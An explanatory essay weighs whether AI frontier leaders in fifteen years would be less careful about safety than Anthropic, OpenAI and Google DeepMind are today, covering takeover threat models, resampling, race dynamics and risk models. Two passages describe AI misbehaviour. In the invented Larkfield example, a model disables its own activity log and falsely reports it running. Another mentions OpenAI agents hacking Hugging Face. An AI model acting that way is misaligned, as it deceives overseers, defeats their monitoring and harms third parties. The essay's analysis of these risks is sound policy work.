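# Whether later leaders in AI would be less careful about safety than today's

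## What is being asked, and about whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary slightly. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which limits the comparison to paid work. Today's best systems do well at some difficult tasks but not others. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of a hard set of research-level physics questions. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Forecasters call the time until AGI, or until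 some comparably powerful system, a timeline.

The main catastrophe in this debate is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against humanity's wishes. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide for people choosing a career, argues that humans will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals. In its account, these systems may be inclined to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and they could succeed in disempowering people. Developers might build them without enough safeguards despite knowing the risk, and this is where a developer's character matters. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that a group of humans could also disempower others by using AI to seize power for itself. An unscrupulous leader would matter there too, but most of the argument is about takeover by the AI systems themselves.

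Many people who fear takeover want more time before AGI, so that researchers can learn how to make such systems safe. Some of them also fear that AGI could come too late. On this view, the few companies now at the frontier, building the most capable AI systems, care unusually much about safety, and others might take their place if AGI takes longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* discusses when it is worth investing in the front-runners, and notes that they are more likely to be overtaken if timelines are longer. Whether the newcomers would be less careful is a separate question, and if they were more careful, the change would be a gain.

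The question is whether the leaders would be less careful about safety if AI became able to cause a catastrophe in fifteen years rather than in two. "Leaders" means the organisations at or very near the frontier when that happens. Even if they would be less careful, that alone would not make the later date worse, because the extra years would also allow more research, which might outweigh the loss of care.

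### Why a developer's character could matter

A company a few months from finishing an AI system that might be capable of takeover has to decide whether to slow down. How much slowing down would hurt its position depends on its lead time, which is how many months ahead of its nearest rival it is. With a six-month lead, it can spend five months on extra tests and still finish first, while with a two-week lead it would lose first place almost as soon as it paused. But a long lead only makes caution easier. The company still has to choose it, and a company in a hurry could use the same six months to pull further ahead.

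The company also has to decide how much alignment tax to accept. This is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making an AI system safe, such as researchers' hours, the wait before a trained model is fit for use, and the tasks that the safer version does worse. According to the LessWrong reference page *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can find methods that reduce it.

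The size of the tax affects how much a developer's character matters. If the tax is close to zero, even a reckless company will probably make its system safe. At the other extreme, labelled "Max Tax" on the same page, making the system safe destroys all of its performance. The only careful choice is then to do without the system, which helps little unless every other developer does the same. Differences between companies probably matter most between these extremes, where a developer can make a system safe and keep it useful, but only with a noticeable sacrifice.

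On deployment, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reckless labs as quick to release capable models with weak protection against misuse. They are also quick to use those models internally without sufficient proof of alignment, meaning proof that the models do what their developers intend. Internal use matters because a takeover could begin with a model that the public never sees.

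For a cautious decision about release, there is a case from April 2026. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, concluded that the hacking abilities of its new Claude Mythos Preview made a broad release irresponsible. It published a 244-page description of the model and gave access only to selected technology partners. As DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts, the aim was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had similar systems. (The danger there was mostly misuse by people, so the case bears on takeover only indirectly.)

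According to the forum essay, such differences arise because leaders' values shield cautious labs from the financial incentives that reckless labs also face. If so, caution depends on fairly few people and could be lost when they leave.

The number of leaders also matters. One developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all others, after which almost no other developer's character would matter. If several developers reach dangerous capabilities within weeks of each other, and a single bad deployment is enough for takeover, much of the risk comes from the least careful among them, so having a careful company in first place is less reassuring.

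### What "safety-conscious" means

An organisation is safety-conscious if it is willing to give up speed, money or position to lower the risk of catastrophe. The definition requires a sacrifice because almost anyone will favour safety when they have to give up nothing for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommended in 2023 that governments and companies show their intentions in AI through costly signals, which are statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it failed to follow through.

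CSET listed four mechanisms for sending credible signals. A public commitment to test every model makes it harder for the sender to back out later. Money put into testing facilities is a sunk cost. Long-running verification, such as accounting for the use of chips in data centres, requires continued spending. And a developer that invests in interpretable models spends money up front but may earn some of it back.

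People often credit a company with being safety-conscious on weaker grounds, such as its executives voicing concern. A speech about extinction is easy to give, and a warning that a product may be dangerously powerful can even help to sell it.

Another is that it publishes safety research. This costs salaries, but the company may have wanted the results anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They ran the benchmarks on dozens of open language models, and scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities, according to the accompanying post, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*. A company could show "safety progress" on those benchmarks by building a stronger model, without giving anything up.

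The remaining ground is that a company's models refuse harmful requests. Companies do give up some performance for this. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) judges that safety filters lowered the overall scores of the two top models on a test of 206 difficult professional tasks. But while refusals stop people from misusing a system, they do not show that the system has no dangerous aims of its own, and a company might install the same filters just to avoid legal trouble.

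An invented company, Larkfield, shows how a company can be careful about safety in some ways and not in others. Its chief executive tells parliaments that AI could kill everyone, and its researchers publish safety methods that competitors adopt. But its chatbot refuses very little and will write a convincing phishing email for anyone who asks. Two weeks before the launch of a new model, Larkfield's testers find that on long tasks the model sometimes switches off its own activity log and then reports that the log is running. A proper fix would take four months. A rival will launch in two months, and Larkfield's largest customer has said it will sign with whichever company launches first.

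If Larkfield launches on schedule, it is not safety-conscious, despite the speeches and papers. If it waits and loses the customer, it is safety-conscious in the sense that matters for takeover, even though its chatbot still writes phishing emails. A better filter would stop the emails but would not change Larkfield's choice about the launch.

The reasons behind real decisions are harder to judge from outside. A company that holds a model back and talks about safety may also have lacked the chips to serve it. For the same reason, a founding mission or a high place in an outside safety ranking is only indirect evidence of what a company would do if being careful required a large sacrifice.

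This term is distinct from two related ones, safety culture and safety framework. Safety culture is the shared habits and incentives that decide how an organisation treats danger in daily work, such as whether the tester who found the missing log is thanked or gets a reputation for causing delays. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In CSET's scheme, a framework ties the company's hands, though loosely if the company can rewrite it at will.

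### How the leader could become less careful

The simplest way for the leader to change is for another company to overtake it. A follower, meaning a company behind the frontier that might later reach it, could find a better method or buy more computing power, or the leader could run out of money. The effect on safety then depends on who the follower is.

A state could also take control, either by nationalising a company or by building its own project. Its motives would differ from a company's, because governments see AI partly as a source of power over other governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

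A government can change the consequences of caution for an AI company without taking control of it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). Anthropic stayed at the frontier, so the government put pressure on a leader without changing who the leaders were.

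The leading company could also keep its lead but change its approach to safety. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais found no mention in them of stepping aside. The new principles do foresee working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, so OpenAI has not entirely dropped the idea of slowing down, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than helping a rival finish first.

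Strictly, only overtaking and state control are changes of leader, but drift inside a company also matters to the claim because a longer timeline leaves more time for it. If companies usually grow less careful as they grow richer, the leader could become less careful even if nobody overtakes it. Drift also weakens the worry about being overtaken. Anyone worried that today's leaders might lose their place in ten years has to compare the newcomer with what those leaders would have become by then, and the companies that were careful in 2026 may no longer be careful.

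### Who leads and who follows

As of December 2026, today's leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, Kan and colleagues ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test, Fable 5.2 second and Google's best model fifth. The followers include Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot in China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Some followers score close to a leader. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's best model 46 points and Google's best 50, while the top-ranked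 model had 58.

### A late arrival and an imposed delay

AGI could come late because it is hard to build, for example if current methods stall and nobody finds the missing idea for a decade. It could also come late because governments, or the companies themselves, hold it back. These two kinds of delay can have very different effects on who leads.

Suppose a careful company is eight months ahead of a careless one in another country, and a new law halts the careful company's work for a year while its rival carries on at the same speed. The careful company comes out of the pause four months behind. A voluntary pause has the same weakness, since the developers most willing to join are likely to be the ones others would least like to see fall behind. By contrast, limits on selling advanced chips to China slow Chinese followers more than American leaders. A pause that bound every developer equally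 might leave the order unchanged, if anyone could enforce it.

Technical difficulty does not single out careful developers, as a pause in one country can. It still affects some developers more than others, because when progress at the frontier stalls, followers can catch up by copying what the leaders already know, and a long search for new ideas favours whoever can pay for it. A person can therefore hope that AGI turns out to be hard and still oppose a pause in one country, or support a well-designed global pause while fearing how ten years of slow progress would change which developers lead.

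The question is mainly about AGI that comes late because it is hard to build. An argument that depends on a badly targeted policy is a reason to oppose that policy, but it gives little evidence about whether later leaders would be less careful.

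## The case that later leaders would be less careful

The case has four premises:

1. Today's leaders are more careful than their likeliest rivals, whether companies or states.
2. A leader's care makes a real difference to the risk of catastrophe.
3. The longer AGI takes, the more likely it is that someone else will be in front when it arrives.
4. Whoever takes over will come from a group that is less careful, on average, than today's leaders.

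The case needs a claim about the whole group of developers from which a future leader could come, not just current rivals, because the leader in 2041 might be a company that nobody has founded yet. It also needs a real chance that the lead will change hands. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were certain to remain the only leaders for fifteen years, the carelessness of their followers would hardly matter.

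The easiest part of this case to accept is that the leaders are more likely to change the longer AGI takes to arrive. Frontier developers rely on large internal stores of code and practical tricks, which a new company would struggle to build up in a year or two. If AGI arrives by 2028, one of the companies already working on it will almost certainly build it. Fifteen years is long enough for a new company to catch up from nothing. Anthropic went from its founding to the record score on Epoch AI's index in about five. Researchers at Forethought similarly think that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, a current front-runner will very likely have done it, but that by 2035 other companies or a government project could plausibly have overtaken the front-runners.

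### How the argument developed

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued against treating AI companies the way climate activists treat oil companies. He wrote that public shaming would most harm "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their staff mixed with safety researchers and took the researchers' arguments seriously. If those companies slowed down, the companies just behind them would take the lead, such as Facebook (now Meta) and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety.

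Alexander imagined that OpenAI might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in 2040, or Facebook might build it in 2044. If regulation slowed every American company, China might build it in 2048. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by 2040, even if they took time and money. He expected less of Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". On those assumptions, four extra years do not seem worth having Facebook build superintelligence instead of OpenAI.

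Alexander said he had made up the dates. He added that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, thirty more years might improve alignment so much that even sceptics would pay attention. A choice between two years and fifteen falls between his examples, so they do not settle it. He was also writing about a campaign that would slow only the careful companies. If AGI is late because it is hard to build, only his belief that the companies next in line care less about safety still applies.

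Four months later the researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised the worry as "the reckless ones will get there first". She thought the AI safety community had dismissed slowing down too quickly. Some of the methods she listed, such as limiting the computing power available for AI, would not necessarily slow careful companies the most. She also listed valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics. For example, hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although these could make a country more competitive and Grace knew of no explicit international agreement to avoid them. So when careful developers hold off, reckless ones do not always go ahead. AI is probably harder to restrain, since it already earns its developers billions of dollars.

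By 2023 the same worry had become an argument for moving faster. Alexander described it in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his response to a statement by the company. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can slow down for two years without losing first place, but only once. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years to study chatbots that can do little harm, while waiting until just before dangerous systems appear would give them two years with systems much more like the ones they will have to control. On this view, the careful developers should go at full speed now and use up their lead later.

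Alexander was sceptical of the plan. DeepMind had thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, and within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The plan also requires companies that have raced for years to become cautious just when their product is most valuable. If leads are this short, a change of leader is easy to imagine even within a few years. But a company that is only a few months ahead cannot use its lead to make AI much safer, so less is lost when a rival catches up.

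Other people who made the argument online in 2023 also hedged it. One listed keeping careful companies in front among the reasons to speed AI up, but would still have slowed progress if given the choice, and hesitated only over a complete five-year stop. Another thought it lucky that the leading companies cared about safety and worried that a delay could change who led, but still expected slower progress to reduce the risk overall.

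Anthropic, one of today's leaders, now uses this argument to explain why it exists. In Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave and why, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it reasons in a passage quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a related point in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that some of Anthropic's rivals do not believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this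 argument, since it justifies carrying on, which is a good reason to check the premises but does not make them false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might shift "towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". If the pause exempted national security, work might move into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent work on alignment. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and they concern pauses rather than AGI that is hard to build. Still, under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That would require a leader willing to hold back an extremely valuable product that was ready to launch.

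### Resampling

Later leaders in AI may be less careful about safety because today's may be unusually careful. A village that happens to get an excellent doctor should expect her successor to be worse, because most doctors are not as good as she was. Similarly, many different organisations could have been at the frontier of AI in 2026. If the ones that got there are more careful than most of the others would have been, the world was lucky, and a longer timeline gives other organisations more time to replace them. Some people in the field call this change of leaders resampling. The new leaders could be more careful than the old ones, but on average they would be less careful.

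The size of the expected loss depends on two things. Let *c* be how careful today's leaders are, *m* the average care of the organisations that might replace them, and *p* the probability that a replacement happens before AGI. The expected care of the leader at that point is

$$(1-p)\,c + p\,m$$

which is lower than *c* by *p*(*c* − *m*). Say that today's leaders score 6 out of 10 for care and their possible replacements average 4. If the chance of a change is 10% over two years and 60% over fifteen, the expected score is 5.8 for the early date and 4.8 for the late one. The later date costs one point. These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the replacements averaged 5.5 instead of 4, the later date would cost only a quarter of a point.

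The formula assumes the frontier has room for only one developer at a time. In practice, a newcomer can join the leaders without displacing any of them, which strengthens the argument in one respect. Much of the risk may come from the least careful developer at the frontier. Adding a fourth developer to the current three cannot raise the lowest standard of care among them, even if the newcomer is more careful than average, and it lowers that standard if the newcomer is less careful than the other three.

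Drift also affects the calculation by changing *c*. If today's leaders had slipped from 6 to 4 over fifteen years, it would make no difference on average whether they still led.

### Why the first companies might be unusual

This case assumes that the first leaders were unusually careful, and a selection effect may have made them so. When DeepMind started in 2010, few AI researchers expected AGI any time soon, and a company devoted to it had no obvious product to sell. The people who founded such companies anyway mostly believed that AGI was possible and would change the world. People who believe that are likely to wonder how it could go wrong, so these founders were unusually likely to take the dangers seriously. The selection effect weakens once there is money to be made. An investor in 2026 can see that AI companies are growing quickly without having any view about AGI, and a company can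 enter the field for the profit alone.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, observes that people who build AI and people who worry about it are philosophically much closer than oil companies and environmentalists are. Both groups want a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for reaching it. But someone who expects AI to bring about a utopia has a strong reason to want it soon, and may accept a good deal of risk to get it.

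The founders of DeepMind fit the pattern. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was, in Alexander's words, "a very early AI safety proponent". Demis Hassabis has said he always imagined that as superintelligence came closer, "the best thing to do might be to pause" work on performance, so that researchers and the world's best mathematicians could study the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove things about them. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's original hope was to gather all the talent in one place under safety-conscious people, who could then check their work without racing anyone. This is only a guess, and Hassabis's remark is weaker evidence about the founding than Legg's thesis because he made it when DeepMind was already well established.

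OpenAI's founders were open about the danger from the start. When they launched the company in 2015, they wrote that the benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom and that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". Sam Altman, a co-founder and now the chief executive, was quoted in an article about the launch as saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yet people who feared a race had hoped that DeepMind could work alone and take its time, and a second company made that impossible. Alexander wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had still not given a good explanation for this.

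*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough and was not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), gives its public benefit as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity, a clause that hints at danger only through the word "responsibly".

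The founders gave up little by warning about AI, so their warnings are limited evidence that they care about safety. Leaving OpenAI was a bigger step, because Anthropic's founders gave up jobs at a leading company for one that had nothing to sell. Anthropic is now worth about a trillion dollars, but they could not have counted on that in 2021. I would expect purely profit-seeking founders to talk about danger less and to hire fewer people who worry about it.

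In all three foundings, people who took the danger of AI seriously nevertheless started a company to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the existing developers a new rival.

### Access for safety researchers

A new leader could be just as careful as the old one but harder for safety researchers to influence. Forethought counts this as a downside of longer timelines. Many people in the AI safety community work at today's front-runners or collaborate with them, and the field is not yet very crowded. This makes leading companies more likely to use the community's new ways of reducing risk and to take up its less common concerns, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Alexander made a related point in 2022, noting that the companies funded their safety teams well and let them study the latest models.

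Forethought expects government control of AI to become more likely over time. Safety researchers would probably find it harder to reach the decision-makers in a government project than the heads of today's companies, even after years of building political connections. Their influence would fall further if the lead moved to China.

These researchers would lose their own influence, but that would raise the risk of takeover only if their methods work and the new leader has no equally good researchers of its own. Some influence could also outlast the companies that now provide it. Karnofsky argues that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that its competitors might adopt, and can try out policies that regulators could later require. Forethought suggests building up AI safety research in China, which would take many years and so is more useful if AGI is far off.

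Researchers can also lose influence while the same companies stay in the lead. Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers openly broke with Anthropic before its stock market launch in November 2026. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including a researcher who had resigned in September. Even on a short timeline, then, the relevant access is what researchers will have in two years, which may be less than they have now. Forethought still thinks takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines, despite the lost influence.

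### People or position

The argument is weakest where it infers that later leaders would be less careful because today's are careful. This follows only if today's leaders are careful because of the people who run them. They may instead be careful because they are in the lead. Journalists, regulators and large customers watch a leader closely, and a company with some lead time can accept a delay. A follower has to catch up and has less of a reputation to lose. If it took the lead, it might become more careful.

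This could shrink the loss a great deal. In the earlier example, today's leaders scored 6 and their possible replacements averaged 4. If being in front accounts for 1.5 points of that gap, a follower that took the lead would rise to 5.5. A change of leader that was sure to happen would then lower the expected score by half a point instead of two. An observer who compares leaders with followers in 2026 sees the full two-point gap and cannot easily tell how much of it would remain after a follower took the lead.

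The founding stories of today's leading AI companies suggest that being in the lead does not fully explain their concern about safety. Their founders were worried before they led the field, so the scrutiny that comes with leading was not what made them worry. Legg wrote his thesis before DeepMind existed, OpenAI's founders warned of damage to society before they had a product, and Anthropic's founders left a leading company to start one that had no lead.

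There are also signs that success makes it harder for a company to stay careful. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 people. Its prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to behaviour, since lawyers write it with investors in mind. Still, if leading makes a company less careful, it would presumably do the same to a newcomer. Today's leaders would then remain the better choice only if they started out more careful and did not lose that care any faster.

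Anthropic is also the best counterexample to the claim that later entrants care less about safety. Someone who accepted the four premises in 2020 would have predicted that the next company to catch up with OpenAI would be less careful. Instead, some OpenAI employees left because they thought it was not careful enough, and they founded Anthropic, which reached the frontier. People with similar concerns could still start organisations that might lead in 2041.

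Starting a safety-focused AI company has become much more expensive. In 2022 Anthropic announced $580 million in funding, most of which, according to Alexander, came from people convinced by its focus on safety. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Researchers who left a leading company today over safety concerns would need funding on something like that scale, and few people with that much money would invest it mainly for safety. Their best chance would come if current methods stalled and the missing idea were cheap to test, because a small group could then reach the frontier again before the large investors arrived.

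## The case that today's leaders are not careful enough for their loss to matter

Some people who fear AI takeover would hardly regret it if today's leaders lost their place. They can agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that someone else will probably lead by 2041. But they reject the second premise of the previous case, that a leader's care makes a real difference to the risk of catastrophe.

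People who make this case start with how far every developer falls short on safety. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped make today's systems possible, wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that "neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely", referring to the United States and China. In September he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

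### Care below the threshold

Suppose two companies, Brackley and Dunmore, are both trying to build AGI. Making it safe requires 100 months of work by a full safety team, and with anything less the system takes over. Brackley would put in 20 months and Dunmore 10. Brackley is twice as careful, but humans lose control whichever company finishes first.

If this argument is right, a longer timeline cannot do harm by changing who leads. It can still help, for example if researchers use the extra years to find less demanding safety methods. But if they cut the requirement from 100 units to 15, Brackley would build a safe system and Dunmore would not, so it would matter a great deal which of them led. The argument is therefore strongest if researchers make very little progress in the extra years, or so much that even Dunmore would meet the requirement.

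The conclusion also changes if risk falls smoothly as care rises. Say that each unit of care removes about 3% of the risk that remains, so that a company taking *x* units leaves a risk of

$$R(x) = e^{-0.03x}$$

With 100 units of care, the risk is 5%. It is 55% with Brackley's 20 units and 74% with Dunmore's 10. Both companies are behaving indefensibly, but replacing Brackley with Dunmore still adds 19 percentage points to the risk. So even if critics are right that every leader takes far too little care, they can be wrong to treat the leaders as interchangeable.

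Nobody knows which picture is closer to the truth, but being unsure where the threshold lies has much the same effect as a smooth curve. Let *T* be the unknown amount of care that AGI requires. Replacing Brackley with Dunmore causes a catastrophe only if *T* is more than 10 and no more than 20. Someone who thinks *T* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200 should give that a 5% chance, which is a lot when the loss would be permanent. Anyone who calls the change harmless has to be fairly sure that *T* is not between 10 and 20.

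Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to being that sure. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent machines would have their own drives, pursue ends nobody intended and have the means to kill everyone. The "anyone" in the title includes careful developers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz leaves open how hard safety will be. He calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic could manage if safety mainly takes good operations and people who care, but he expects things to go badly for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

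People who hold the threshold view usually want to slow every developer down, since no choice of leader would be good enough. The objection that reckless developers would then build superintelligence first assumes that being first is worth something. Grace points out that if unaligned superintelligence would probably destroy the world as soon as someone used it, it is at least as useless to its builders as a machine with no purpose. People might still build it by mistake or because they misjudge the danger, but they would have no underlying economic incentive to. She also notices a double standard among safety researchers, who enthusiastically take on the enormous technical problem of aligning a superintelligence but dismiss persuading people to slow down as too ambitious. It is far from obvious that persuasion is much harder. Grace has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow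 AI, but thinks the first guess should be "probably".

Anthropic answers that a careful company also makes other companies more careful. A spokesperson told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies begin to compete on safety. In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the same argument in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate who scrutinises AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also called the strategy "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier.

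On the smooth curve, this could help a lot. If Brackley's example raised Dunmore's care from 10 units to 16, the risk with Dunmore in front would fall from 74% to 62%. The increase in risk if Brackley lost the lead would also shrink, from 19 percentage points to 7. The better a race to the top works, the less it matters who leads afterwards, provided that the followers keep their new habits once nobody is setting the example. But someone who is confident that AGI needs 100 units of care would expect the rise from 10 to 16 to make no difference.

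### Whether worried founders sped up the race

A harsher charge is that the companies founded out of concern for safety have made the danger worse. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase danger. They also recall advising Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to scale AI up, which means training ever larger models with ever more data and computing power. That push led to the large language models behind today's chatbots.

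Critics say that OpenAI's success with ChatGPT set off a race among technology companies to release models, and that Anthropic added another strong competitor. Suppose AGI will arrive three to five months sooner because Anthropic exists. Losing that time would be more serious if AGI is close. The loss would be roughly an eighth to a fifth of the remaining time if AGI would otherwise be two years away, but less than 3% if it would otherwise be fifteen years away.

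Defenders reply that somebody else would have scaled language models anyway, and that there might then have been no leading company that worried about takeover. Some also think an early start was good for safety. Computer chips keep improving, so a company that began scaling years later could have trained much larger models immediately. Progress would then have been faster, and researchers would have had less time to study weak systems before strong ones appeared. Critics fairly respond that the race itself drew a great deal of money into making chips, so some of the hardware that would supposedly have been available to a late starter exists only because OpenAI started early.

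People can also easily mistake "somebody would have done it" for "somebody would have done it at once". Grace's example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. She suspects that people who think about AI tend to treat any pressure as if it were unlimited.

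Language models probably would not have been delayed by eleven years. Google researchers had already published the design that the GPT models use, and several rich companies employed people who could build on it. The defence seems stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because OpenAI had already shown what scaling could do by the time Anthropic began. But Anthropic's founders had done much of that work at OpenAI, so the two cases are hard to separate.

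However many months were lost, replacing Anthropic in 2035 would not bring them back. The history matters for later leaders because the earlier case treats the founders' fear of AI as a sign that they would act carefully, yet people who feared a race helped to start one. If fear of AI is a poor guide to what a company will do, replacing today's leaders with people who lack that fear might be a smaller loss than it appears.

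The companies may also still be speeding up AI development. The main worry now is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Bengio calls the companies' pace towards it "relentless". If a careful leader moves the frontier forward faster than its replacement would, the world gets a more careful leader but less time before more capable systems arrive, and it is not obvious which matters more.

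Soares (2026), writing as So8res, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, on the grounds that they think they can do it more safely than the competition, has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, being the most careful company in the race is not enough of an excuse. Soares is confident about this responsibility but does not claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral.

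### Incentives and a reputation for safety

Even if risk does fall smoothly with care, a change of leader could be harmless, because Brackley and Dunmore might end up equally careless once in front. Many critics expect roughly this, because they think investors, customers and rivals shape a company's conduct more than its founders do.

Some of the people who think today's leaders are not careful enough have worked on safety inside a leading company. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He says his complaint is not about any one company. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but Benton puts that down partly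 to luck. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's ethics, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, suggests that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safety guardrails do.

Bengio accepts that the chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in. He writes that each American company thinks it has to develop the technology first because it alone would use it morally. A company that believes this has a reason to speed up whenever a rival comes close, however worried its founders are. Calvin's complaints included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded to him that this and other things could have been handled better.

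The pressure also affects individuals. Bengio admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he now calls this motivated reasoning. It took ChatGPT to change his mind. Someone with a large shareholding in an AI company presumably finds it even harder to take such warnings seriously.

If incentives determine how careful a leader is, the founders' values make little difference, and replacing the founders would do little harm to safety. But this argument applies only to companies. A government project would have no shareholders or paying customers to satisfy, though it would face other pressures.

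Critics also say that talk of safety is useful to the companies. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center added in its announcement that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and accused the company of weakening its safety policy and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

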